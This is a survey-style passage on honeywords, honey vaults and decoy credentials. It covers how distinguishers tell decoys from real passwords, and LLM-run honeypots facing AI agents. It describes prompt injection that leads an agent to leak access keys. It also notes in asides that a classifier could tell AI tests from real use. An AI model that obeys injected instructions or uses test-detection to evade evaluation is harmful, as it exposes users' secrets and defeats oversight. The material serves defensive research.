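Because popular passwords now appear among the decoys too, the thief ranked sweetwords by likelihood ratio, using the leaked half to estimate users' real habits. This ranking exposes any password whose probability the model underestimates. When Wang and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with real frequencies, the PCFG was accurate for rare passwords but poor for the most popular ones. A plain frequency list had the opposite strengths, and the Markov model fell between them.

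Wang and colleagues therefore built a generator that gives equal weight to all three. Its measured flatness was 11%, and the thief entered 1,113 accounts before the 10,000th wrong guess, about twice the ideal. This was a large improvement on the 2013 methods, although they warned that a better attack might reduce that improvement.

That warning is worth taking seriously because the combined generator's protection depends on the thief using the same data. The generator gives every password in its training list a probability of at least a third of its frequency there. If the thief estimates popularity from the same list, no password on it can have a likelihood ratio above three, so the thief can learn little from those passwords. That limit doesn't apply to a thief with a better estimate of users' habits.

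Decoy design therefore has to account for what a thief knows. Slides for the 2018 study by Wang and colleagues list four types of thief in a table. All four have the stolen file and public information, such as old leaks and the method that generated the decoys. One has only this, one also knows users' personal details, one also knows the order in which users registered, and one knows both.

Registration order is often easy to find from user numbers or public profiles. If a site makes decoys from passwords already on file, an attacker can use this order to tell which passwords were available when each user joined. According to the slides, knowing the order is enough to break "honeyindex", a scheme that uses other users' real passwords as decoys.

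In *How to Attack and Generate Honeywords*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2022) worked out the thief's best strategy for each of these four combinations of knowledge, then used several kinds of password model to develop a generator to match each one. To resist a thief who knows Alice's birthday, the generator must have it too, and must put it in her decoys about as often as people like her put their birthdays in real passwords.

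Even a well-chosen model has to learn users' habits from a finite sample. Su and colleagues measured how much data the frequency list, the PCFG and the Markov model need to approximate the target distribution. Even for fairly small password distributions, bringing the total variation distance below 0.1 took millions of passwords and often tens of millions. As a rough rule, the sample had to be about ten times the size of the distribution. A site with a few hundred thousand users doesn't have that many passwords, so it would have to use passwords leaked from other sites. Those sites' users may have different habits, and a thief can download the same leaks.

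## Decoys and distinguishers that are both learned

Wang and colleagues tested password models whose form was chosen in advance, such as a pattern filled with pieces. From about 2020, researchers tried neural networks, which learn for themselves what passwords look like. An attacker can train one too, and *PassGAN for Honeywords* (2020) analysed a game in which both the defender and the attacker use PassGAN, a neural password generator. Several later studies trained only the generator, then tested its decoys against people or a fairly simple program.

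### Decoys borrowed from other users

*HoneyGen* (Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos, 2021) trains FastText, a network, on a site's own passwords. FastText gives each password a position in a 100-dimensional space by adding up values it has learned for short runs of characters, so passwords that share fragments tend to lie close together. The site uses the nineteen passwords nearest to Alice's as her honeywords. In a network trained on the RockYou leak, the neighbours of "loverose1" included "loverose01", "loverme23" and "loveernie1".

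These decoys look real because other users chose them. *HoneyGen* also includes a tweaking method, which changes the case of some letters, swaps symbols and occasionally alters a digit. Its hybrid method applies those tweaks to the neighbours.

The test used 13 leaks, with 50,000 passwords of at least eight characters from each. The simulated thief looked up each sweetword in a leak from a different site and tried the most popular one. On average, the first guess was right 15.9% of the time against tweaking, 12.7% against the hybrid and 8.7% against plain neighbours. With perfect decoys, it would have been right 5% of the time. Dionysiou and colleagues described the output of both the hybrid and plain neighbours as indistinguishable from real passwords.

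Their own results give reasons for doubt. Against plain neighbours, the thief scored below 5% on seven of the 13 sites, and as low as 2% on one. On those sites the thief's lookup did worse than picking at random, probably because some of the borrowed decoys were more popular than the user's own password. The low scores are therefore due to a poor attack at least as much as to good decoys, and they pull down the average.

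Some sites were also much weaker than average. On passwords from the video app Dubsmash, the thief's first guess was right 29.8% of the time against plain neighbours. The thief got into about 334 of the 50,000 accounts before using up 61 wrong guesses, compared with about three if the decoys had been perfect.

Dionysiou and colleagues also reported flatness at least 1.7 times lower than that of Wang and colleagues' generators. But the thief in the older study could learn from half of the target site's own passwords, a large advantage over learning from a leak from somewhere else. The comparison also left out Wang and colleagues' best generator, a combined one with a measured flatness of 11%.

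In a separate test, 33 people looked at lists made by the hybrid method and picked the real password first about 6% of the time. Dionysiou and colleagues took this as evidence of resistance to "highly sophisticated attackers". But this was a weaker test than their popularity lookup, which had done about twice as well against the same method and which they themselves called "by no means optimal". They recommended the hybrid even though it scored worse than plain neighbours, because they expected it to hold up better against attacks they had not tried.

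### A generator with a distinguisher inside it

*HoneyGAN* (Yu and Vargas Martin, 2023) uses a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake passwords, and the discriminator tries to tell them from leaked ones. After 200,000 rounds of training, only the generator is used. It produces a pool of 50,000 fake passwords, from which the site assigns each user the nineteen most similar to their real password.

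The similarity measure is crude because it counts how often each character occurs and ignores the order, so anagrams count as identical. For the password "deshaun96", one chosen decoy was "naueds09", which scores 0.82, while "deshaun87", which keeps the name and changes only the number, scores 0.78.

Yu and Vargas Martin compared HoneyGAN with tweaking and FastText neighbours in three ways. They measured how similar the decoys were to the real password. They ran a program that favoured sweetwords resembling leaked passwords, and averaged its success over every guess limit from one to twenty. Finally, they asked 272 information technology workers to rank the twenty entries in each list by how likely they were to be real.

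| Method | Similarity to the real password | Program's average success | Average rank people gave the real password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweaking | 0.63 | about 92% | 8.9 |
| FastText neighbours | 0.26 | about 69% | 6.7 |
| HoneyGAN | 0.82 | about 60% | 12.5 |
| Perfect decoys | – | 52.5% | 10.5 |

The last row is what blind guessing would give. HoneyGAN came out best in every column, but the ranking of the other two methods depends on the column. FastText decoys were much less similar to the real password than tweaked ones, yet they worked far better against the program. People, however, found the real password soonest among the FastText decoys. So neither similarity nor human judgement reliably predicts how well decoys will work against software.

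People ranking at random would have put the real password at 10.5 on average, so the figure of 12.5 suggests that HoneyGAN's decoys looked more genuine to the participants than the real passwords did. With only six lists per method, the effect may come from the particular passwords chosen.

The FastText decoys in this comparison may have been unusually poor. Those for "deshaun96" include "cutechica1" and "felli1330", which look nothing like it, whereas the neighbours printed in *HoneyGen* are close variants. Yu and Vargas Martin trained on only a subset of RockYou, and they note that the quality of FastText's decoys depends strongly on the amount of training data.

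### Decoys from GPT-3

Borrowed or invented decoy passwords rarely contain the user's own details, so a thief who knows Elena's name would notice "Elena1986@327" among them. The 2022 thesis *Raising the bar for password crackers* therefore paired HoneyGAN with Chunk-GPT3, a method meant to fool thieves who have personal details.

*Honey, I Chunked the Passwords* (2023) describes Chunk-GPT3, a method that splits the password into chunks of characters that often occur together in real passwords, here "Elena", "1986" and "327". The site then prompts GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, for similar passwords that contain those chunks. The method doesn't need to identify which chunk is a name or a birth year, because the decoys keep all of them. GPT-3 also needs no training on passwords.

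Keeping the chunks can create a new clue. For "toby2009bjs", GPT-3 returned "tobyEmma2009bjs", "toby2009Katiebjs", "toby2009bjsKaitlyn", "toby2009bjsRiley" and "toby2009bjsSavannah". Every decoy adds a name to the real password, so anyone reading the list can see which entry is different. The instructions for Elena's password capped the length of the decoys, which should reduce this problem.

The test that Chunk-GPT3 passed also measured similarity. A language model called MPNet converted each sweetword into a vector, and the GPT-3 decoys lay closer to their real passwords than the decoys from two rival methods did. The five decoys for "toby2009bjs" would presumably do well on that test. But it doesn't measure whether users choose each entry as often as the generator produces it, which is what a thief cares about.

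Other tests of GPT decoys did use a distinguisher. In a pilot experiment in *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models* (Yu and Vargas Martin, 2022), people saw a username and tried to tell real passwords from decoys. They found this extremely difficult with GPT-3's decoys, but just as difficult with decoys made by tweaking, a kind of method that software had already beaten. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) hid 1,000 real passwords among decoys from the later model GPT-3.5. An attack based on Wang and colleagues' work had a success rate of 15.15%, which the study reported as lower than for earlier automatic methods.

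### A new distinguisher against the old decoys

In 2024, researchers tested a neural classifier called PassFilter on several of these generators, under three assumptions about what training data a thief would have. They included two *HoneyGen* methods, tweaking and neighbours. In earlier tests, a popularity lookup had succeeded about 16% of the time against tweaking and 9% against neighbours. PassFilter's first guess was right up to 52.78% of the time against tweaking and up to 14.82% against neighbours. For decoys from GPT-3.5, the paper gives both 14.19% and 14.92%.

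The measured protection of the tweaking method collapsed when the thief changed, even though the decoys were the same in both tests. Withstanding every known attack doesn't limit how well a new one might work.

The result for neighbours is less clear. The 9% was an average over 13 very different sites, and the old lookup had already reached 29.8% on the worst of them, twice PassFilter's best figure. Some of the rise to 14.82% may therefore come from the choice of passwords. Even so, learned decoys were much harder to pick out than tweaked ones. They came within ten percentage points of the ideal, though only against the distinguishers tried so far.

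### Whole vaults of decoys

A password manager keeps a user's passwords in one encrypted file, the vault, which a single master password unlocks. Someone who steals the file can try master passwords on their own computer. Most wrong guesses produce gibberish, so the thief knows at once when a guess is right.

A honey vault removes that signal. Each wrong master password unlocks a different decoy vault, full of plausible fake passwords. The thief can then identify the real vault only by trying passwords on websites, which limit the number of attempts. The encryption's formal security proof holds only if the generator produces decoy vaults that match real ones.

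Convincing fake password vaults are harder to make than single honeywords. People reuse and adapt their own passwords, so the fakes in a vault have to resemble one another as a real person's passwords do. Until recently, researchers had only 276 suitable vaults to study. In *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled almost 64 million by matching email addresses across 28 leaked files.

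They trained their generator on 7 million real vaults from this data. It is a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it writes a vault one character at a time. It takes the user's earlier passwords into account, so it can learn how people reuse passwords. Their strongest distinguisher was DeBERTa, a language model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on the same 7 million real vaults and 7 million decoys from the generator under attack.

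DeBERTa gives each vault a probability D of being real. If it were an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of real and fake vaults, D/(1 − D) would equal the likelihood ratio that the best possible thief uses. A thief with enough examples of real and fake vaults can therefore approximate the best strategy without writing down the probability distribution of either. The same approach could work for AI tests, since anyone with enough records of tests and real use could train a classifier on them.

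Cheng and colleagues attacked three generators. The oldest, from 2016, uses a Markov model of single passwords and five extra parameters for reuse. The second, from 2021, models how each new password resembles the earlier ones. The third is the new Transformer. The study's accuracy measure is the same quantity as AUROC, so guessing gives 50%.

| Generator | Best older attack (AUROC) | DeBERTa (AUROC) | Accounts lost per vault | Accounts lost with both safeguards |
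|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, 2016 | 70.2% | 95.8% | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Reuse model, 2021 | 66.3% | 83.8% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Transformer, 2025 | 57.6% | 64.35% | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The pattern seen with PassFilter recurs with the 2021 scheme. Older attacks, designed by experts for honey vaults, reached at most 66.3% against it, and then a general-purpose text classifier reached 83.8%. None of the eight attacks exceeded 64.35% against the Transformer. This is the best result for any of the three generators, but its decoys are still distinguishable, since by the rule given earlier an AUROC of 64.35% means that the total variation distance (TV) between real and decoy vaults is at least 0.14. DeBERTa dates from 2021 and is small by today's standards, so a larger model might be better at telling them apart.

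### What a better decoy saves

The fourth column gives the average number of accounts a thief using DeBERTa enters in 1,000 login attempts. This number falls much less than the AUROC does. The Transformer looks far better than the 2016 scheme on the usual test (64% against 96%), but it reduces the average number of accounts entered only from 0.76 to 0.51.

This is because much of the thief's success comes from trying the vaults that the most common master passwords unlock, which doesn't require recognising decoys. Cheng and colleagues simulated a thief who does only this and ignores how realistic each vault looks. Against the Transformer, that thief entered 0.50 accounts, almost as many as the thief with DeBERTa. Even a perfect generator would leave losses of about this size.

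Several older attacks did worse than ignoring the vaults' contents. They gave a few vaults enormous scores, which did little harm when the thief only had to rank vaults but misled a thief who had to weigh the scores against the popularity of master passwords. With one of these attacks, the thief got into only 0.29 accounts from the 2021 scheme's vaults, compared with 0.49 for a thief who ignored their contents. A distinguisher that ranks vaults well can therefore still mislead a thief if its confidence is wrong.

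Two simple safeguards reduced losses more than the better generator did. One is to leave out of the honey vault any password for a site that allows unlimited login attempts, because a thief can use that site to test as many vaults as they like. This reduced the Transformer's losses from 0.51 to 0.31. The other is to open ten accounts that the user never uses and store them in the vault, so that any login to them raises an alarm and prompts the user to change every password. Together, the safeguards reduced losses to 0.11.

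The unused accounts are decoys too, and a thief may be able to tell them from real ones. The 0.11 figure assumes that the thief can identify half of the real accounts as real, for instance because those websites don't send login alerts. If the thief couldn't identify any of them, losses would fall to 0.016, about a seventh as much.

Cheng and colleagues rightly conclude that even a poor generator can be useful with these safeguards. The quality of the generator still matters, though, because the 2016 scheme loses three times as many accounts as the Transformer even with both safeguards in place. These figures come from a simulation in which the vaults were pieced together from leaks and the master passwords were invented, so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact losses.

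They also argue that the contest between generators and distinguishers has a limit, because as decoys approach the real distribution, even a thief who knows that distribution exactly gains less and less. The flatness theorem supports this for honeywords, since a small TV limits how much any thief can gain. But nobody has measured how close the Transformer's decoys are to real vaults, only how well eight attacks did against them. They conjecture that more advanced attacks may not raise the losses much, but their own results are a reason for caution. Against the 2021 scheme, DeBERTa raised the losses by about a third, even though the best older attack had entered no more accounts than a thief who ignored the vaults' contents.

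### How much data a close match needs

Measuring TV directly requires knowing the true distribution, so Su and colleagues created one. They trained a model on a password leak and treated its distribution as the true one. They then trained a fresh model of the same kind on samples from the first and calculated the TV between the two models. This favours the defender, because the second model already has the right form and only has to learn the parameter values.

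The table gives the smallest sample they tried that brought TV below 0.1.

| Leak behind the "true" model | Frequency list | PCFG | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-ticket site, 130,000 passwords | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Yahoo, 440,000 passwords | 5 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Duowan, 5 million passwords | 50 million | 30 million | 10 million |

Decoys are very weak when they are built from too little data. A frequency list trained on 100,000 samples from the ticket-site model had a TV of 0.43, and the best thief would have found the real password 47.5% of the time. With 2 million samples, the thief's success rate fell to 8.2%.

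For the frequency list and the PCFG, the distance shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many passwords. Reducing the TV distance from 0.1 to 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many, or several billion for a distribution like Duowan's.

Real passwords do not follow a PCFG or a Markov model exactly, so either generator would still have some error no matter how much data it was trained on. Neural networks are more flexible and might avoid part of that error, but Su and colleagues did not test them. The Transformer was trained on 7 million vaults, and DeBERTa could still tell its output from real vaults more often than chance.

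A real thief faces the same shortage of samples when estimating the true distribution. Su and colleagues point out that a thief's ability to find the real password depends on how good that estimate is.

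## When the distinguisher knows more than the decoy-maker

Suppose a thief steals Alice's list of twenty sweetwords and finds "bike123z" among nineteen other passwords that look just as natural. Statistics about passwords in general would not help the thief choose. But if the thief also has leaked records from another site, where Alice's password was "bike123", the thief can easily pick "bike123z".

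The other leak is side information, anything a distinguisher knows beyond the items in front of it. It changes the distribution that decoys have to match. Honeywords are flat against a thief with no side information if they follow the distribution of passwords across all users. A thief who has seen "bike123" can use a much narrower distribution, the passwords chosen by people who also chose "bike123". A generator that perfectly matches the distribution across all users can still be far from this narrower one.

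As a rough calculation, suppose a generator is perfectly flat against an ordinary thief, but 43% of users have the same password at another site whose records the thief holds. The thief recognises those passwords at once and guesses at random on the remaining lists. The success rate is then 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.05, or about 46%, instead of 5%. Adding more honeywords would not protect the 43% who reused their passwords.

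A site can collect its users' personal details, such as birthdays, and put them in its decoys, but it seldom knows the passwords they use on other sites, which thieves can buy. A 2020 report counted more than 15 billion stolen credentials in criminal marketplaces.

### Missed thefts and false alarms

*The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2024) tests honeywords against a thief with this kind of side information. It also measures how easily someone who has stolen nothing can set off the alarm, which most earlier studies neglected.

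They defined one experiment for each failure. In both, a user chooses a password p, and the site generates n honeywords for it. X stands for the same user's passwords at other sites. The site raises the alarm after α honeyword logins on the account, where α is normally 1.

In the false-negative experiment, the thief has the stolen list and X, and picks a set of sweetwords to try. The thief wins if the set contains p and fewer than α honeywords. The false-negative probability is the best thief's chance of winning, which equals flatness when α is 1.

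Its ideal value is α/(n + 1), because if the entries are indistinguishable, the thief can do no better than pick α of them at random. When p is among those α entries, at most α − 1 are honeywords, so the alarm doesn't go off. With 19 honeywords, the ideal is 5% for α = 1 and 15% for α = 3.

In the false-positive experiment, an outsider doesn't have the list but knows the real password p and how the generator works. The outsider may try up to β passwords on the account and wins if at least α of them are honeywords. Ideally, the chance of winning is about 0. The outsider knows p because the attacker could be a malicious user of the site targeting their own account.

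### Results on leaked passwords

The data came from 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords. Huang and colleagues grouped the passwords by user, linking two addresses if they had the same username and at least one password in common. They dropped anyone with only one password. This left about 196 million users with an average of 2.9 passwords each, and 48.5% of them reused passwords. Linking addresses through a shared password builds some reuse into the data, but 48.5% is within the 43% to 51% range estimated in earlier work. Every remaining user has at least two leaked passwords, so the results apply only to people whose passwords have already leaked elsewhere.

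The simulated thief used a neural network trained to recognise passwords chosen by the same person, and tried the sweetword most similar to any password in X. The simulated outsider ran the generator on the real password and tried 1,000 of its outputs. If the generator ranked its outputs, the outsider started with the most probable.

They tested 22 generators, including most of the kinds described earlier. They also adapted two neural networks from password cracking, which had been trained on leaks to predict how people alter a password between sites. One (P2P) produces a list of edits, and the other (Tweak) writes out the altered password. The table gives the results for a system that raises the alarm after a single honeyword login.

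| Generator | Thief undetected, 19 honeywords | Thief undetected, 99 honeywords | False alarm, 19 honeywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2P | 54% | 47% | about 89% |
| Tweak | 56% | 50% | over 27% |
| *HoneyGen* hybrid | 57% | 49% | about 100% |
| Chunk-GPT3 | 58% | over 50% | over 27% |
| The other 18 | over 59% | over 50% | over 27% |
| Ideal | 5% | 1% | about 0% |

As with flatness, these measured rates are only lower bounds. The false-alarm figures are also optimistic because the outsider had only 1,000 guesses. Other researchers recommend that an account withstand a million guesses from someone targeting it.

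The 18 generators in the fifth row include the combined generator, which had a flatness of 11% in 2018 against a thief who knew nothing about the individual user. Even a little side information helps the thief a lot. When Huang and colleagues limited the thief to one other password per user, the success rate against P2P fell only from 54% to 48%.

The four generators that resisted the thief best all imitate the user's own password, which makes their decoys easier for an outsider to guess. If a password ends in three digits and the generator changes only those digits, it can produce at most 999 decoys, and 1,000 guesses cover all of them and the real password. The *HoneyGen* hybrid starts from the password's nearest neighbours in its training data, so an outsider with the same network can look up the same neighbours. Decoys that don't resemble the user's password are usually harder to guess,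 but the thief can discard them because they don't resemble the user's other passwords either.

The site can raise α so that a single lucky guess doesn't trigger an alarm, but this also gives the thief more tries. With every generator that brought false alarms close to zero this way, the thief got in more than 81% of the time. Using 99 honeywords instead of 19 helped slightly against the thief but raised the lowest false-alarm rate from about 27% to 34%.

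For some users, no decoy generator could do much better. If Alice uses one password everywhere, a thief who has seen it elsewhere will consider it more likely than any decoy.

Huang and colleagues called an account "easy" if one of its sweetwords exactly matched a password in X. Between 43% and 47% of accounts were easy, depending on the generator and the number of honeywords. On these accounts, the thief succeeded at least 93% of the time against P2P and almost 100% of the time against most other generators. P2P probably did better because it sometimes produced a decoy that the user had as a password elsewhere.

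Even at a 7% chance of detection per account, a thief who enters 100 accounts has less than a 0.1% chance of avoiding every honeyword. P2P is therefore still likely to raise an alarm after a large theft, but the site can't trust that alarm, because an outsider who knows one user's password can set it off about 89% of the time.

### Passwords made by a machine

A password manager can generate a different random password for every site, which removes the clue that reuse gives a thief. Honeywords for such passwords matter mainly at sites that store passwords in a form they can decrypt, because a thief can't realistically recover a long random password from a good hash.

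Huang and colleagues collected passwords from two popular password managers, LastPass and 1Password, in 38 configurations. A configuration determines, for example, whether a password contains symbols or leaves out look-alike characters such as "1" and "l". All the passwords had 14 characters, and each simulated user kept the same configuration at every site.

Decoys that look like human choices are easy to distinguish from a real password that is a random string. The full version of *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) reports that a thief succeeds almost 100% of the time when the decoys come from general models of human passwords. Making decoys by randomly changing the last three characters of the real password reduced this to 27%, but an outsider could then cause a false alarm 37% of the time. Changing four characters reduced false alarms to 9% but raised the thief's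 success rate to 37%.

Huang and colleagues then used the password managers themselves to make the decoys. When they used one configuration for every user, or picked one at random for each user, the thief still succeeded more than 94% of the time. They succeeded when they inferred which configuration had produced the user's password and generated the decoys with it. Their classifier identified the configuration correctly about 91% of the time. The thief's success rate fell nearly to the ideal, and false alarms almost disappeared.

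Drawing the decoys from the same generator as the password avoids the trade-off because they don't have to resemble the password itself. The generator also has too many possible outputs for an attacker to guess the decoys. Even 14 random lowercase letters allow more than 10^19 combinations, so 1,000 guesses have almost no chance of hitting one of 19 decoys. For an AI test, the generator would be whatever process produces the model's real work, which testers can approximate by replaying deployment data.

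The thief can regain the advantage by seeing more of the user's passwords than the site has. Suppose Alice's password manager leaves out look-alike characters. The site has only one of her passwords, which could also have come from a manager set to allow those characters. If the site wrongly assumes they are allowed, some of its decoys will contain them. A thief who has 99 of Alice's other passwords, and finds no look-alike characters in any of them, can rule out those decoys.

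In most of the simulated accounts the thief had only one other password, so this made little difference to the average. When Huang and colleagues gave the thief 99 other passwords, the success rate rose noticeably for the six configurations they plotted. They suggest that password managers could encourage users to change their settings regularly, which would make old passwords a poorer guide to new ones.

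Honeywords would work better overall if more people used password managers. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced a third or two-thirds of users' own passwords with generated ones, and the trade-off between missed thefts and false alarms improved as the share of generated passwords rose. But in a university survey they cite, 77% of respondents used a password manager and the same percentage reused passwords.

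### Bernoulli honeywords

If a site can't match what the thief knows, it can design its decoys so that the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. *Bernoulli Honeywords* (Wang and Reiter, 2024) does this by giving every possible password except the real one the same small probability, h, of being a honeyword, independently of the others. The bank of decoys is therefore no longer a short list chosen to be convincing.

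A site could not store such a list directly, so it uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. In the tests, the filter has 128 bits for each account. Twenty hash functions convert any password into positions in the filter, and the site treats the password as a sweetword if the bits at all those positions are 1. The site sets the bits for the real password to 1, then sets enough others at random to give the chosen value of h. The honeychecker stores the positions for the real password, so it can raise an alarm when someone logs in with a different sweetword.

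An outsider who tries ℓ wrong passwords on one account has a 1 − (1 − h)^ℓ chance of entering at least one honeyword. Knowing about the user, or even knowing the real password, doesn't change that chance. Wang and Reiter choose h so that ten million guesses, whether spread over ten accounts or a thousand, have at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. Roughly one in 100 million possible passwords is then a honeyword. If such attacks lasted four months each and followed one another without a break, they would expect less than one false alarm every three years.

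They prioritize avoiding false alarms because administrators often fail to act even on good evidence of a breach. In an earlier study, Tripwire, researchers registered decoy accounts at many websites, each with the same password as a matching email account. A login to the email account suggested that someone had stolen the website's passwords. The researchers reported apparent breaches to 18 sites. Only a third replied, one said it would force a password reset, and none told its users.

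In exchange for the guarantee, the scheme protects individual accounts less well. A thief with the filter will try the most likely password that the filter accepts. If Alice's password would be the thief's millionth guess, there is only about a 1% chance that the thief will hit a honeyword first. If it would be the hundred-millionth, the chance is about 63%. The scheme therefore gives little protection to a user with a weak password, and relies on the thief wanting many accounts.

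In a simulation based on a Chinese train-ticket site, the thief knew users' names, birth dates, phone numbers and other details. The thief could try about 20% of the accounts before the site had a 50% chance of detecting the breach. That share fell to about 6% when the site stopped each user from choosing any of the million passwords easiest to guess from their name and birth date. Setting h low enough for less than one false alarm in several thousand years made detection slower. With that setting and no blocked passwords, the thief could access more than 65% of accounts before detection became likely.

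Wang and Reiter report much better results for a university and a virtual-pets website, where the first account was enough to expose the thief almost every time. Those results are probably too favourable. Under the curve they fitted to the virtual-pets data, no user has a password among the thief's first 390,000 or so guesses, and for the university the figure is about seven million. A thief would first target users whose passwords are weaker than that.

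Reused passwords are an even harder case. A thief who already has Alice's password from another site will almost certainly try it before any honeyword. By Huang and colleagues' figures, a thief could enter about 43% of exposed users' accounts this way with almost no risk of setting off an alarm.

A thief without those leaks can also try Alice's sweetwords at other sites, where only the real one is likely to work. To catch this, Wang and Reiter adapted an earlier system, Amnesia, which lets one site monitor another for login attempts with its honeywords without revealing them. Their version also works without a honeychecker, but it can detect a breach only when the real user next logs in.

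### Why sites do not use honeywords

No major authentication platform has adopted honeywords, according to *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, a position paper written twelve years after Juels and Rivest proposed them. Companies have shown some interest, and the paper reports at least 39 patents on honeywords and related methods, some held by IBM and Symantec.

The paper gives mostly practical reasons. Common sign-in standards such as OAuth2 and OpenID Connect don't include honeywords, so a company would have to rework its login system and make sure the extra check caused no noticeable delay. Decoys also have to obey the site's password rules, or they will stand out. A typing mistake or a phone's autocorrect could set off a false alarm. Few studies have compared the competing schemes under the same realistic conditions, so it is hard for a company to choose one.

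Security teams also have more familiar defences, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, like a code from a phone. A study cited in the paper found that it reduces the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%. Honeywords can instead reveal that someone has stolen the password file, but the paper suggests that companies may doubt whether this is worth the cost. These explanations are the judgement of two researchers, who also list the slow adoption among their open questions.

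HYPR, an identity security firm, found that 76% of organisations still rely on passwords as their main way of logging in (The Next Web, 2026).

Huang and colleagues' results make it hard to accept the position paper's argument that researchers have made substantial progress on generating decoys and that deployment is now the main gap. The strongest attacker in the position paper's comparison has large password datasets and statistical tools, but not the user's passwords from other sites. Easier deployment would not stop a thief who has those passwords from recognising the decoys.

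## Decoy credentials and decoy computers facing AI agents

Some decoys give an intruder more to inspect than a honeyword, which only has to look right. Security teams plant honeytokens, which are fake data such as access keys, log files or database entries, and treat any use of them as a sign of a break-in. They also run fake servers, which have to answer whatever the intruder types. The intruder may now be an AI agent, a language model that runs commands and acts on the results by itself.

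### Writing and scoring fake files

Language models make honeytokens easy to produce. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, the source of the GPT-3.5 honeywords described earlier, used general-purpose models to write seven types of decoy, including invoices, server logs and configuration files. The researchers assembled 210 prompts from interchangeable phrases and then had to judge which worked best, though they admitted that this kind of assessment is inherently imperfect.

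Their most detailed score was for robots.txt, the file that tells search engines which parts of a website to skip. Five of the ten points came from security researchers' impressions, two from correct formatting, and three from similarity to the files of 846 popular websites. Ninety-nine prompts earned full marks on the first two parts, so similarity decided the ranking among them. But a file got the most similarity points by matching the average exactly. The real files blocked 76 paths on average with a standard deviation of 229, which suggests many short files and a few very long ones. A generator with a perfect score would write an average file every time and never produce the unusual ones, and an intruder who saw several of its files might notice.

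Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that most fake credentials lack context. Real keys carry labels that follow their owner's naming habits, and an intruder who has read a company's files will know those habits. A thief's side information creates the same problem for honeywords. *PHANTOM* therefore fills its decoys with the company's own domain, services and teams, using fixed rules instead of a language model. On a believability score from 0 to 1, its decoys averaged 0.778, compared with 0.576 for generic templates. "Human acceptance" rose from 6% to 100%.

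A program scored these decoys for believability, and no person judged them. The 100% is the share of decoys that scored at least 0.65. The program awards points for company-specific terms, which the generator inserts. With only 32 decoys per method, the experiment mostly confirms that the generator works as Weinberg designed it to. It is still unknown whether an intruder would believe the decoys.

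### A key that looks right and a key that works

AI agents also need protection from this kind of theft, because they often hold access keys for the tools they use. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them and reveal a key. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) place fake keys in the text the agent can see, and a monitor raises an alarm if one appears in the agent's output.

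The DP-HONEY generator is a small model similar to the Markov models used for honeywords. For each credential format, it counts how often one character follows another in real examples. It then adds random noise to the counts and uses them to generate new strings. The noise gives the generator differential privacy, which limits how much any single real credential can influence it but does not make the fakes indistinguishable from real ones.

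Chauhan and Revankar describe testing the output with five distinguishers, including a check of the format, a measure of how random the characters look and a small neural network. They aimed for fakes that pass these tests and say that passing them proves nothing about other tests. Their results table reports how often the monitor detected a leaked fake, which was 99% of the time in a small set of scenarios, but omits the distinguishers' success rates.

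For many access keys, the string may be the easy part. A computer generates them at random, so a defender can often draw decoys from the same process, as Huang and colleagues did with password managers. The harder part is everything around the string. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for the chance of catching an attacker who picks one visible credential at random:

chance of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

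Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of fakes, and β is the chance that the monitor misses a leaked fake. With one real key, nineteen fakes and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is about 94%. But Chauhan and Revankar warn that the first factor can collapse if something other than the string shows which key is real, such as a visible link between a key and the tool that uses it. The attacker then takes only the real key, even if all twenty strings are statistically identical.

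They treat such a link as a setup mistake that their decoys can't protect against. Their prototype avoids it by keeping the real credentials in a separate table, which the tool software reads but the model does not. The table serves the same purpose as the honeychecker in a honeyword system. Some part of any working system has to record which credential is real, and the decoys are only as effective as the separation between that record and the intruder.

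### Servers that make up their answers

Administrators setting up a fake server have long had to choose between a fixed script and a real computer. A script is safe and cheap but easy to detect. A real computer is convincing but dangerous, because an intruder might take it over and use it. A language model offers a third option, since it can invent a reply to almost any command without executing it.

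*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, found that many projects had converged on a similar design. A filter answers simple requests from stored replies and sends only unusual ones to the language model, along with a record of the intruder's earlier actions. This saves money and helps keep the answers consistent.

The survey groups the ways of scoring such decoys into four categories: believability, fidelity, the burden on the attacker, and the burden on the defender. Believability is usually scored by human judgement or by textual similarity to real output. Fidelity is how closely the replies match a real system's in content and timing. The burden on the attacker includes having its methods revealed. Bridges and colleagues regard the two burdens as the real measure of success, and use believability and fidelity to explain why a decoy fails.

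Results on believability depend heavily on the test. In a study covered by the survey, Weber and colleagues had five computer science students judge more than 1,400 GPT-3.5 replies, and the students found only 52% convincing. In another study, nearly 80% of 18 participants thought a decoy run by a language model was more realistic than a scripted version. These results are compatible because it is much easier for a decoy to seem more realistic than a script than to pass for a real computer.

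A language model can make a decoy computer's output more convincing, but it can't make the commands work. It can produce the message shown when a download finishes, for example, but no file arrives. For this reason, Bridges and colleagues conclude that simulation alone will not fool a skilled person. Most automated attacks, by contrast, are too simple to need a good decoy. In one live deployment, 99.2% of activity was basic scanning, so the results are weak evidence of how the decoy would fare against a capable attacker. The survey proposes AI agents as the right opponent for these decoys and calls for experiments that test them against each other.

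### Agents that know a honeypot is possible

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate 16 small web applications, such as a shopping cart and a password login, and had AI agents try to break in. The researchers told the agents that the target might be a honeypot and that they could report it and leave. Each agent also attacked real versions of the same applications, which showed how often it raised false alarms.

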